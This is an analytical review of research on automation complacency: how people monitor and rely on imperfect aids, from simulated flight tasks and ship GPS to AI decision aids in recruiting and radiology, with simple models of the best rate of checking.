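Reliability matters in the model both as one property of the system and through this feedback, because the more reliable an aid is, the more often its user experiences no harm from not checking. But a failure that the user misses feels the same as a success, so an unreliable aid can also encourage users not to check. The model can therefore explain both why complacency occurred with the Navy's low-reliability aid and why monitoring tends to get worse as reliability rises.

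Parasuraman and Manzey's model can explain both good and bad monitoring of a poor aid, partly because they gave its inputs no numerical weights. Good monitoring could be attributed to the failures people had noticed, and bad monitoring to their other tasks. Without weights, the model does not predict how much extra workload would cancel the benefit of a visibly unreliable aid, or how often an aid must change to keep its user alert. A demanding test would vary workload, constancy and reliability in the same experiment and record both where people looked and which failures they noticed.

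## Is it complacency or a sensible use of attention?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. If two displays show faults equally often and each fault lasts only an instant, the person will miss about half of the faults, however careful they are.

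On one view, people are complacent only if they check less often than they should, so researchers have to work out the best rate of checking before they can call anyone complacent. In a 2003 paper, Moray called monitoring complacent if it is less frequent than the best rate, "eutectic" if it matches that rate, and sceptical if it is more frequent. Merritt and colleagues also define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring, although their survey had no optimum to compare people with.

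Moray and Inagaki also thought that calling operators complacent blamed them unfairly. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The MATB is a fair example because its display does little to reveal a failure.

Their argument also raises a problem for the manual baseline. An aid leaves fewer malfunctions for its user to find, so the best rate of checking may be lower with the aid. People who catch a smaller share of malfunctions with the aid than without it could then be using their attention sensibly.

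### The best rate of checking

A small model, invented here for illustration, shows how the best rate of checking depends on the aid's reliability. Malfunctions arrive at an average rate λ and the aid handles a share *r* of them, so failures arrive at an average rate λ(1 − *r*). The person looks at the gauges every *T* seconds. Each look causes a loss *c* by taking attention from other tasks, and each failure causes a loss *L* for every second it goes unnoticed.

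Looking costs *c*/*T* per second. A failure begins at a random moment between two looks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 seconds before the person sees it. The total cost per second is

cost = *c*/*T* + λ(1 − *r*)*LT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when *c*/*T*² equals λ(1 − *r*)*L*/2, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (λ(1 − *r*)*L*)).

The Navy's low-reliability aid missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, and its high-reliability aid missed two. The best interval between looks is therefore √(7/2), or about 1.9, times as long with the better aid. If a user should look every ten seconds with the poorer aid, a user with the better aid should look about every 19 seconds.

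Ignoring this difference does little harm. Someone who checks the better aid every ten seconds loses only about 20% more than the minimum. Because the extra loss is so small, people may never learn from experience to adjust how often they check.

The model changes if failures do not last, as in the MATB. Suppose that a person can catch a failure only within *D* seconds, and let *L* now stand for a fixed loss for each failure missed. Looking more often than every *D* seconds brings no benefit. Someone who looks less often catches a share *D*/*T* of the failures, so the cost per second is

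cost = λ(1 − *r*)*L* + (*c* − λ(1 − *r*)*LD*)/*T*.

Only the second term depends on *T*. If λ(1 − *r*)*LD* is greater than *c*, the second term is negative, and the person should look as often as is useful, which is every *D* seconds. If it is smaller than *c*, the person should not look at all, because each look saves less than *c*. Intermediate rates are never better than both extremes.

The table applies both versions to a task with 16 malfunctions in ten minutes. The third column assumes that failures last until someone notices them and that ten seconds is the best interval for the 56.25% aid. The last column assumes that failures clear after ten seconds and shows how large the loss from a missed failure must be, measured in looks, for checking every ten seconds to be worthwhile.

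| Malfunctions the aid handles | Failures left per ten minutes | Best interval if failures last | Loss that justifies checking if failures clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 16 | 6.6 seconds | 3.75 looks |
| 56.25% | 7 | 10 seconds | 8.6 looks |
| 87.5% | 2 | 19 seconds | 30 looks |
| 99.9% | 0.016 | 3.5 minutes | 3,750 looks |

A sensible person would check the 56.25% and 87.5% aids differently only if missing a failure were as bad as wasting between 8.6 and 30 looks. Above that range, they would check both equally closely, and below it they would ignore both. So although the Navy researchers did not find a difference between their two constant aids, this is poor evidence that people were monitoring irrationally.

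Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people might rely on an aid either fully or not at all, which could explain why participants in the 1993 experiment seemed insensitive to reliability. They offered this as a possible description of behaviour, and in the second version of the model it is also the best policy.

The drop below the manual baseline could be sensible too. If missing a malfunction is as bad as the effort of six looks, a person working by hand should check every ten seconds, but the same person should stop checking when an aid is on, even the one that misses seven malfunctions in 16. Their detection rate would collapse when the experimenter switched the aid on, even though they had made no error of judgement.

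However, sensible checking doesn't easily explain why users of the alternating aid did better than users of the constant aids. The constant low-reliability aid left seven failures for its users to catch in every block, as many as the alternating aid left in its worst blocks. In both versions of the model, its users should have looked at least as often as users of the alternating aid. Yet users of the alternating aid caught a far larger share of failures than users of the constant aids, with no measurable harm to their other tasks. Users of the constant low-reliability aid were therefore probably checking too little, unless users of the alternating aid were checking too much.

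This inference assumes that people knew how often their aid failed. Nobody had told them, and the display hid the failures they missed. Someone who believes an aid rarely fails may be checking it as often as they should, given that belief. Their mistake is then not finding out how good the aid is, which they would have learned by watching it closely for a few minutes at the start.

### Neglecting a good aid and a poor one

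Judging people by whether they catch failures can give the opposite result from comparing how often they check with the best rate. In the version of the model in which failures last, a person who checks the 99.9% aid every three minutes notices a failure after 90 seconds on average, which would look like complacency in most experiments. But the best interval is three and a half minutes, so this person is slightly sceptical. A person who checks the 56.25% aid every 20 seconds notices a failure after ten seconds on average, but is complacent because they should be checking twice as often.

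Schuler pooled earlier studies and found that people generally check less as an aid becomes more reliable, but an ideal observer would too. Under Moray and Inagaki's definition of complacency, the graded claim is therefore true only if people's checking falls faster than the ideal observer's. The prerequisite claim has even less support under this definition, because a poor aid calls for more checking and so leaves people more room to check too little.

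People can check even an excellent aid too seldom, because the best rate of checking also depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a failure could do. The officers of the Royal Majesty sailed for more than 34 hours without noticing that their GPS position was wrong, and the grounding cost about $7 million. Suppose the GPS could be expected to fail like this once every three and a half years, which is how long it had been reliable. There are about 900 periods of 34 hours in that time, so if the officers had checked once in each period, each check would have been worth about $7,800. Even if only one such failure in 100 ended in a grounding, each check would have been worth about $78. Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver took little effort, so on any reasonable estimate the officers checked too seldom.

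In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones describes operators as making a similar trade-off, between the lower workload of monitoring less and the perceived risk that the automation will fail. An operator can get this wrong by underestimating the risk, which in the model means using the wrong value for λ(1 − *r*), or by accepting too high a risk, which means using too low a value for *L*. Better information about the aid might help with the first error but would do little for the second.

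### Experiments that measured looking

The Navy experiment, the single-failure experiments and the studies by Bailey and Scerbo measured detection rather than how often people checked, so they cannot show directly whether anyone checked less often than was optimal.

Onnasch and colleagues used eye tracking in 2012 to meet Moray and Inagaki's demand for evidence about monitoring strategies. They found that people adapted their monitoring to the aid's reliability, but they did not calculate how often people should have looked, so they could not tell whether anyone adapted too much. Metzger and Parasuraman's study has the same limitation. The controllers who missed the aid's errors had looked at the radar display less than the others, but they may still have looked often enough.

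Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto did calculate a best rate. They had recorded eye movements in their replication of the Navy experiment, in which 24 people each worked for 12 ten-minute blocks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares these recordings with an ideal division of attention.

They assumed that a person can look at most once per second and must divide these looks among the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel task. To find out how often people needed to look at each task, they ran a pilot study in which people looked at one window at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome. They then gave each task an error score from 0 for perfect performance to 1 for complete failure. For the gauges, the score was the share of the aid's failures that went undetected. For the other two tasks, it was the share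 of time that the aircraft or the fuel level spent outside its limits. They defined the best strategy as the one with the lowest total score.

With the 87.5% reliable aid, the best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The best strategy with the 56.25% reliable aid was almost the same, with 22.8% of looks going to the gauges instead of 23.2%.

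The earlier model gave a best interval 1.9 times as long for the better aid. The disagreement arises mainly because Bagheri and Jamieson used the share of failures missed, which makes missing both of two failures exactly as bad as missing all seven of seven. If every missed failure did the same harm, missing everything would do three and a half times as much harm with the poorer aid, and its user would have more reason to look. Counting each failure equally seems closer to what matters in a cockpit, where a neglected engine fault doesn't become worse when the aid catches the others.

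By Bagheri and Jamieson's standard, people with the constant 87.5% aid looked at the gauges too little. Their monitoring was significantly worse than optimal, while that of people with an alternating aid was not. This is the most direct evidence of complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense. It would be weaker if each failure counted equally, because the more reliable aid would then need less checking.

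The evidence about the poorer aid is less clear. Users of the constant 56.25% aid looked at the gauges significantly more than users of the 87.5% one. The 56.25% group's overall division of attention was still significantly worse than the ideal, but that could be because people in every group looked too much at the fuel and too little at the tracking task. Bagheri and Jamieson do not report how this group's monitoring of the gauges alone compared with the ideal. The replication therefore does not show that people checked the poor aid too little, which it would have to show to refute the prerequisite claim on this definition.

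The instructions may explain why users of the poorer aid did better here than in the Navy experiment. Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that all three tasks were equally important, whereas the Navy researchers told theirs to concentrate on tracking and fuel. Under an instruction like the Navy's, participants should treat a missed gauge as less serious, so the best rate of checking is lower.

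Bagheri and Jamieson themselves doubted that users of the 87.5% aid were complacent. They expected complacency to grow the longer people used a highly reliable aid, but these users' monitoring got worse over the first three blocks and then improved. By the eighth block it was comparable with that of the other groups. That is a good reason to doubt that complacency develops the way they expected. But someone who improves after checking too little for most of an hour still checked too little until then.

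The same people still detected significantly fewer failures even after their visual monitoring had improved. They may have looked at faults without noticing them, or they may have just had bad luck, since each block had only two failures. Either way, a researcher with only the detection rates would have concluded that their monitoring never recovered.

Bagheri and Jamieson also suggested a cause other than trust. Finding a failure rewards a person for looking, and psychologists Harry Jerison and J. F. Wing had argued in 1963 that such rewards help control how often people look. At the same rate of looking, users of the poorer aid find three and a half times as many failures as users of the better one. Users of the better aid usually find nothing when they look, so they could lose the habit of checking even if they knew exactly how reliable the aid was.

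The calculated optimum is only a rough guide. It assumes that people never take their eyes off the screen, although they have to look down to press keys, and that they look at regular intervals, although a sensible person would check the fuel more often as a tank approached its limit. The estimates for the tracking task came from five people and those for the fuel task from three. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treated the optimum as a reference point rather than a target that participants could reach.

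They also found that someone following the ideal strategy could do almost perfectly on all three tasks, and would catch nearly every malfunction even without an aid. This led them to question whether the MATB's gauges need automating at all. It also makes it harder to argue that participants had to neglect the gauges to keep up with their other work. But people in the Navy experiment caught only about 75% of malfunctions by hand, so the task was harder in practice than the calculation implies.

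### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Some critics doubt that complacency is a useful scientific concept at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers mistake for a scientific one. They made three charges against such models:

- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into parts that researchers can measure.
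- No evidence can prove them false.
- People easily extend them to situations that they were never meant to cover.

The first two charges apply well to any study that infers complacency only from missed failures, because its explanation is circular and no observation could count against it.

A review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch illustrates the third. Aerossurance reports that the branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it examined from 2005 onwards. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back from its work site with trains still running, having done so safely earlier that day. The team agreed that complacency was a factor. No automated aid was involved, so experiments on monitoring gauges do little to explain what went wrong.

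Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008, in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*. They argued that many experiments support the three concepts in their title, and that researchers can define them in measurable terms. But complacency is not one of the three, and evidence that trust is a sound concept does not necessarily show that complacency is too.

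Moray and Inagaki's definition provides a better defence. It replaces a vague state of mind with two quantities, the rate at which someone checks and the rate at which they should. Researchers can also use it to find that a particular person is not complacent. Bagheri and Jamieson set out to test whether their participants were complacent and came to doubt that they were. The definition comes close to what Dekker and Hollnagel proposed, which was to study features of human performance instead of uncertain states of mind.

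The dispute continued after Parasuraman and Manzey published their 2010 model, which traces complacency to biased attention. *The danger of losing situation awareness*, a later article, calls the model circular and cites John Flach's warning about such explanations 15 years earlier. Joost de Winter suggested as a compromise in 2014 that researchers could treat disputed concepts as operational, defining each as whatever a given procedure measures. The article rejects this, arguing that a concept still has to represent something in the world.

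Bagheri and Jamieson's results show why that objection matters for complacency. Late in their experiment, users of the 87.5% aid were still doing badly at detection but had caught up with the other groups in looking. If complacency is whatever a researcher measures, these users were complacent by the first measure and not by the second.

Eye tracking avoids circularity when people fail to look at a fault, because the recording is evidence of their attention that doesn't depend on the miss. It doesn't help when someone looks straight at a fault and misses it. If a researcher infers from the miss that the person was not paying attention, the explanation is circular again. An experimenter could avoid this by blanking the screen at unexpected moments and asking what the gauges had just shown, whether or not there was a fault.

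## Does a less accurate decision aid or AI adviser protect its users?

The MATB experiments tested only silent failures, but a decision aid, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis or screens job applicants, can also give wrong advice. If people scrutinise advice from a more accurate aid less, a less accurate aid might protect them by keeping them alert.

Experiments provide fair evidence that people accept a smaller share of the wrong advice from a less accurate aid. But they provide little evidence that people make better decisions overall with such an aid, because it also gives more wrong advice.

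### Missing advice and wrong advice

People using decision aids show complacency much like that seen in the MATB. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with an aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. When the aid failed to prompt its users, they caught 59% of the events, although the instruments still showed those events. People working without the aid caught 97%.

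Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect with a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers without the program detected 46% of the cancers that it left unmarked, and readers with it detected only 21%. An unmarked film seems to have reassured them. Each study used only one aid, so neither can show whether a less accurate one would have done less harm.

Wrong advice can do more damage than missing advice. In a 2015 experiment by Wickens and colleagues, people ran a simulated environmental control process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and then failed, giving some people no diagnosis and others a wrong one. People who got no diagnosis took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while accuracy fell much more among those who got a wrong one.

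This makes sense because a person waiting for a diagnosis can see that none has arrived and can start looking for the fault. A miss that looks like an all-clear, as in the MATB, gives no such cue and may be the worse kind of error. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller*, found a marginal trend in this direction, with controllers doing slightly worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms.

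### Comparing better and worse advice

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared aids that were right 60% and 80% of the time in a simulated command-and-control task, in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. People chose correctly 89% of the time without an aid, but only 70% of the time when the aid's advice was wrong. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came from the more reliable aid, as the graded claim predicts.

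The 60% aid can be less safe overall even if each of its errors does less harm, because it makes more of them. Suppose people choose correctly 95% of the time when either aid is right, and 70% of the time when the 80% aid is wrong. With the 80% aid, they get 90% of all decisions right (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%). To do as well with the 60% aid, they would have to choose correctly 82.5% of the time when it is wrong. That is 12.5 points higher than with the 80% aid, so about two thirds of the 19-point drop would have to disappear.

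Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, measured both kinds of result. They had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle, and participants also judged whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate. The information was accurate on 65% of missions for half of the participants and on 90% for the others. The recommended vehicle could be the right one even when the information was wrong, so these figures may understate how often the advice was right.

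People with the 90% accurate aid were more likely to accept wrong advice, and people with the 65% accurate aid were more likely to reject right advice. Overall, those with the better aid still made faster and more accurate decisions. The greater accuracy didn't require any skill, since someone who always took the recommendation and called the information accurate would have been fully correct on 90% of missions with the better aid and 65% with the poorer one.

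The researchers also showed some participants how the aid had calculated its scores. This removed the extra tendency to reject correct advice from the poorer aid, but people with the better aid remained just as prone to accept wrong advice, probably because they had stopped reading the explanation. In an earlier study that Gegoff and colleagues describe, people directing a swarm of simulated vehicles accepted more advice without verifying it when the aid was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable.

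A bad enough aid can hinder its users. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with an aid that was right 50% of the time, and with no aid. Because there were two possible answers, the 50% aid was no better than guessing. Students could have ignored it, and they received feedback after every trial, but they still answered more slowly with it than with no aid.

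Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong, taking this as a sign that they weren't engaged in the task. But these students may have relied on the aid most, so the remaining results could understate how much a good aid's errors mislead people. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random from trial to trial, and reliability then had less effect. People evidently need some chance to learn which aid they are using before its record can affect how they treat it.

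### The cost of working out the answer

A person may accept advice because working out the answer takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets this out as a formal model. Let *a* be the aid's chance of being right, *p* the person's own chance after doing the work, *V* the value of a correct decision and *k* the cost of the effort. Accepting the advice is worth *aV* and doing the work is worth *pV* − *k*, so a rational person accepts the advice when

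*a* > *p* − *k*/*V*.

Suppose someone would be right 80% of the time without the aid, and would give up to a tenth of the value of a correct decision to avoid the effort. This person accepts advice from any aid that is more than 70% accurate. The table shows the results for three aids.

| Aid's accuracy | What the person does | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | Works out the answer | 80% |
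| 75% | Accepts the advice | 75% |
| 85% | Accepts the advice | 85% |

The 65% aid does protect this person compared with the 75% aid, but only because the 75% aid is accurate enough to be tempting and still less accurate than the person's own judgement. In this model, once an aid is more accurate than its user, making it less accurate can't help. The model also leaves out people who combine the advice with their own evidence, and they could do better than they would with either alone.

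When more is at stake, saving effort should matter less in deciding whether to rely on an aid, so people should do more of the work themselves. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override AI advice and more accurate when advice was available. In one of the experiments, people also asked for advice much less often when money was at stake. But payment did not make them as willing to withhold judgement as people who had no AI advice, so saving effort is only part of the explanation.

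Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a related model in which the aid's signal is sometimes clear and sometimes ambiguous. The user puts in effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt. A more accurate aid leaves doubt less often, so its user puts in less effort and misses some errors that effort would have caught. The accuracy of the final decisions can therefore fall as the aid improves, then rise again as the aid approaches perfection.

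The model assumes that a person who makes the effort is always right. A useless aid therefore gives results as good as a perfect one, because its user always makes the effort. Dell'Acqua adopted the assumption for simplicity and acknowledged that it is unrealistic. If careful people are often wrong in practice, getting them to make the effort improves results much less.

### The recruiter experiment

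Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters either no aid or one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time.

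The first 12 applications were practice, eight of them with the aid, and the recruiters learned after each decision whether it was correct. The main results come from the other 32 applications and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check. The table combines the average for recruiters without an aid with Dell'Acqua's estimates of how much each aid changed it.

| Aid | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' correct decisions | Correct if the aid had decided alone |
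| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no advice | 20.2 | 72.3% | no aid |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 85% |
| Perfect | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 100% |

Recruiters with the 75% aid spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% aid, a clearly significant difference. But those with the 85% aid spent about as long as recruiters with no aid, so the better aid did not noticeably reduce effort. The poorer one increased it, perhaps because people spent time deciding whether to believe it. Recruiters with the poorer aid did not open significantly more of the applicant's information, and their extra time fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the task to about eight in the second.

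Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the 85% aid were less accurate than those with the 75% aid. The accuracy of their decisions differed by only one percentage point, which was far from significant (*p* ≈ 0.5). His conclusion depends on a second measure, also preregistered, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so that a confident mistake scores worse than a hesitant one. The 75% aid raised this score by 0.29 points and the 85% aid by 0.08, a borderline difference (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

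Popular accounts of the study claim more than its results support. The HBS AI Institute presents it as foundational research on human disengagement. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), claims that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's estimates, they did slightly better, though not significantly so. Dell'Acqua also writes that users of the poorer aid learned to work with it and improved, but the aid's benefit was almost the same in both halves of the main task.

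Collins points out that the recruiters' main problem was deferring too little to the aid. If they had always followed the 85% accurate aid, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. Even with the perfect aid, which they were told was over 99% accurate, they made the wrong decision about 15% of the time.

The share of advice that recruiters followed raises a further doubt. Combined with their accuracy, it implies that they accepted about half of the 85% aid's wrong recommendations but only about one in 20 of the 75% aid's. Such strong protection is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time by themselves. If they had ignored the 75% aid completely, and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, yet they followed it only 53% of the time. Small errors in these estimates would greatly change the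 calculated acceptance rates, so relying on those rates would be unwise.

Along with the accuracy figures, recruiters read that the better aid had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the poorer one had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Collins suspects that these words had more effect than the numbers. Recruiters can't have learned much from the practice round, because on average the poorer aid would have given 6 correct recommendations out of 8 and the better one 6.8.

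The reliability figure people are given can affect how reliable they think an aid is, though. Zhang and colleagues recount a study in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. People who had heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% gave more accurate estimates. Dell'Acqua's experiment remains good evidence that people spend more time on advice from an aid that is described as worse, but weak evidence that this improves their decisions.

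### Telling good advice from bad

A wary user can reject more of an aid's advice, but the extra scrutiny helps only if they can recognise which recommendations are wrong. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, many now define it as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Telling an aid's wrong recommendations from its right ones requires some judgement that doesn't come from the aid. Someone who knows only that an aid is right 75% of the time has no reason to reject one recommendation and accept the next. If there are two options, they will be right 75% of the time by accepting every recommendation, and less often if they reject some at random.

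Even a person with an independent opinion may not know when to prefer it to the aid's. The unaided recruiters were right 72% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, then when the two disagreed, the 85% aid would be right about 68% of the time and the 75% aid about 53%. Overriding the better aid would usually be a mistake, and overriding the poorer one would be a mistake only slightly more often than not. Recruiters could do better only if they knew which of their own opinions were more likely than usual to be right.

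People in a recent experiment had little of this knowledge. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI whose accuracy was fixed at 75%. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, but about two thirds of these overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Their final answers were right about 64% of the time, well below the AI's 75%.

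How the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. A less accurate aid might have the same limitation. If it only makes people more suspicious of all its advice, they will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice, as users of the 65% aid did in the vehicle experiment.

Asking people to form their own view first may help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared ways of combining people with a model on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. There was no such gap when people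 answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

But an independent judgement does not always protect users from wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed their treatment recommendation to fit the wrong estimate, even though their own reading of the images gave them reason to reject it. They combined a wrong classification with the right recommendation in only 4.3% of readings.

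### Medical experiments with planted errors

Most of the medical experiments described here give everyone the same aid and insert errors on purpose. They are often good evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, but they are not good evidence on whether a less accurate aid would mislead them less.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known example, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, and some of the markings pointed to aneurysms that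 weren't there. Both studies grouped readers by experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false AI finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

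Inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in both studies, which fits the idea that people need their own judgement to reject bad advice. The brain-scan percentages come from only 30 readings per group, so it is uncertain whether the most experienced readers were as unaffected as they appear. In the mammogram study, the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

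An aid that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a poor record by clinical standards, still misled very experienced radiologists. A high error rate evidently doesn't protect users by itself. But the ten correct suggestions at the start may have created a good first impression that lasted despite the later errors, especially if the radiologists never learned which suggestions were wrong.

Telling users that an aid is poor may not protect them either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. This goes against the simple idea that bad aids keep people alert, but it doesn't conflict with the graded claim, because the same clinicians might have followed a system with a better reputation even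 more often.

Outside the laboratory, an aid's accuracy can depend on its user. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports a study by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators used a live ultrasound aid on the same five patients. The aid's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between operators, because how an operator holds and aims the probe affects the image the aid receives. The operators' biopsy recommendations were no better after they saw the AI's result (69.2% correct) than before (69.8%).

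This is a weak natural experiment on accuracy. With five patients, 40% and 100% mean two and five correct answers, so luck could explain much of the range. Operators were not randomly assigned to a worse aid, and those who took poor images may also have been worse at judging the advice.

### Advice that sounds right

Participants in the recruiter experiment learned their aid's accuracy from the instructions, and those in the vehicle experiment received feedback after every mission. Chatbot users often have neither kind of information, so they have to judge an answer partly by how it reads.

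Fluent, assured language may therefore make a weak system seem better than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern about generative AI in medicine, but none of the studies the review identified had tested it directly. To test it, researchers would have to vary how confident the answers sound independently of how often they are right.

Studies of programmers give some indirect support. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from the early years of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Programmers found errors in generated code hard to spot, and one said they didn't understand it as well as code they had written themselves. When there were many suggestions, some programmers checked them quickly by looking for familiar keywords and structures, which incorrect code can also contain.

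In one of the studies, by Vaithilingam and colleagues, people using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. They spent much of their effort checking whether the generated code was correct. The tools have improved greatly since then, and none of this research compared a better version with a worse one. But it shows that a fallible adviser can take up much of its users' attention without improving their decisions.

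## What follows for designing and deploying aids in critical settings?

An organisation that knows its aid is imperfect can make two opposite mistakes. One is to assume that users will stay alert because they can see the aid fail. In the Navy experiment, people seem to have monitored even the low-reliability aid badly. The other is to make the aid worse, or hold back an improvement, to keep users alert. People do tend to watch a worse aid more closely, but they also have more failures to catch.

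### Counting what gets past both

For safety, what usually matters most is how many malfunctions get past both the aid and the person. If the aid handles a share *r* of malfunctions and the person catches a share *d* of the rest, then

joint performance = *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

Onnasch and colleagues set *r* and measured *d* in their 2012 alarm experiment. The table converts their detection rates to results per 100 malfunctions, assuming people dealt with every malfunction the alarm signalled.

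| Malfunctions signalled | Missed by the alarm | Caught by the person | Missed by both | Joint performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68.75% | 31.3 | 23.4 | 7.9 | 92% |
| 75% | 25.0 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 93% |
| 87.5% | 12.5 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 95% |
| 93.75% | 6.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 97% |

People with the best alarm noticed the smallest share of its misses, yet the fewest malfunctions got past them. They overlooked 49% of its misses, while people with the worst alarm overlooked 25%. But the worst alarm missed five times as many malfunctions, so people using it would have had to overlook only about 10% of its misses to do equally well.

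The advantage of the best alarm may shrink with practice. By the last ten-minute block, the joint scores that Onnasch and colleagues recorded no longer differed significantly between the four alarms. But people with the worst alarm by then spent more of their looking time on the gauges than people with the best ones. Even if practice closed the gap in scores, people with the worst alarm had to work harder for the same result.

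### When the aid stops working

The formula also shows the main danger of a good aid. If the aid breaks down completely, *r* falls to zero and joint performance falls to *d*, the person's own detection rate. If the 2012 rates carried over to a breakdown, people with the worst alarm would catch 75% of malfunctions and people with the best one only 51%.

That is a large difference, but breakdowns would have to be common to justify choosing the worse alarm. Suppose both alarms break down equally often. The best alarm is about five percentage points ahead while it works and 24 points behind while it is broken, so it lets fewer malfunctions through overall unless more than about 17% of them happen during breakdowns. This calculation assumes that every malfunction is equally harmful, which may be wrong if breakdowns tend to come at bad moments, such as during a power failure that also disables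 other equipment.

A better remedy is to make it obvious when an aid has broken down, which it wasn't on the Royal Majesty. A display should look different when the aid has checked and found nothing than when it has stopped checking. The backup also needs its own source of information, which the ship's position alarm lacked.

Automating less of a job may preserve the skills people need if the aid fails, but it doesn't ensure that they will check the automated part. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that automated more or less of a supervisory task. People had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid, but complacency appeared with all the aids.

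### Handing the task back

One way to keep people in practice is to return the automated task to them now and then. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this over three half-hour sessions of simulated flight. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring from the aid for ten minutes. People in a second group did so only if their own monitoring had fallen below a set standard. A control group kept the aid throughout.

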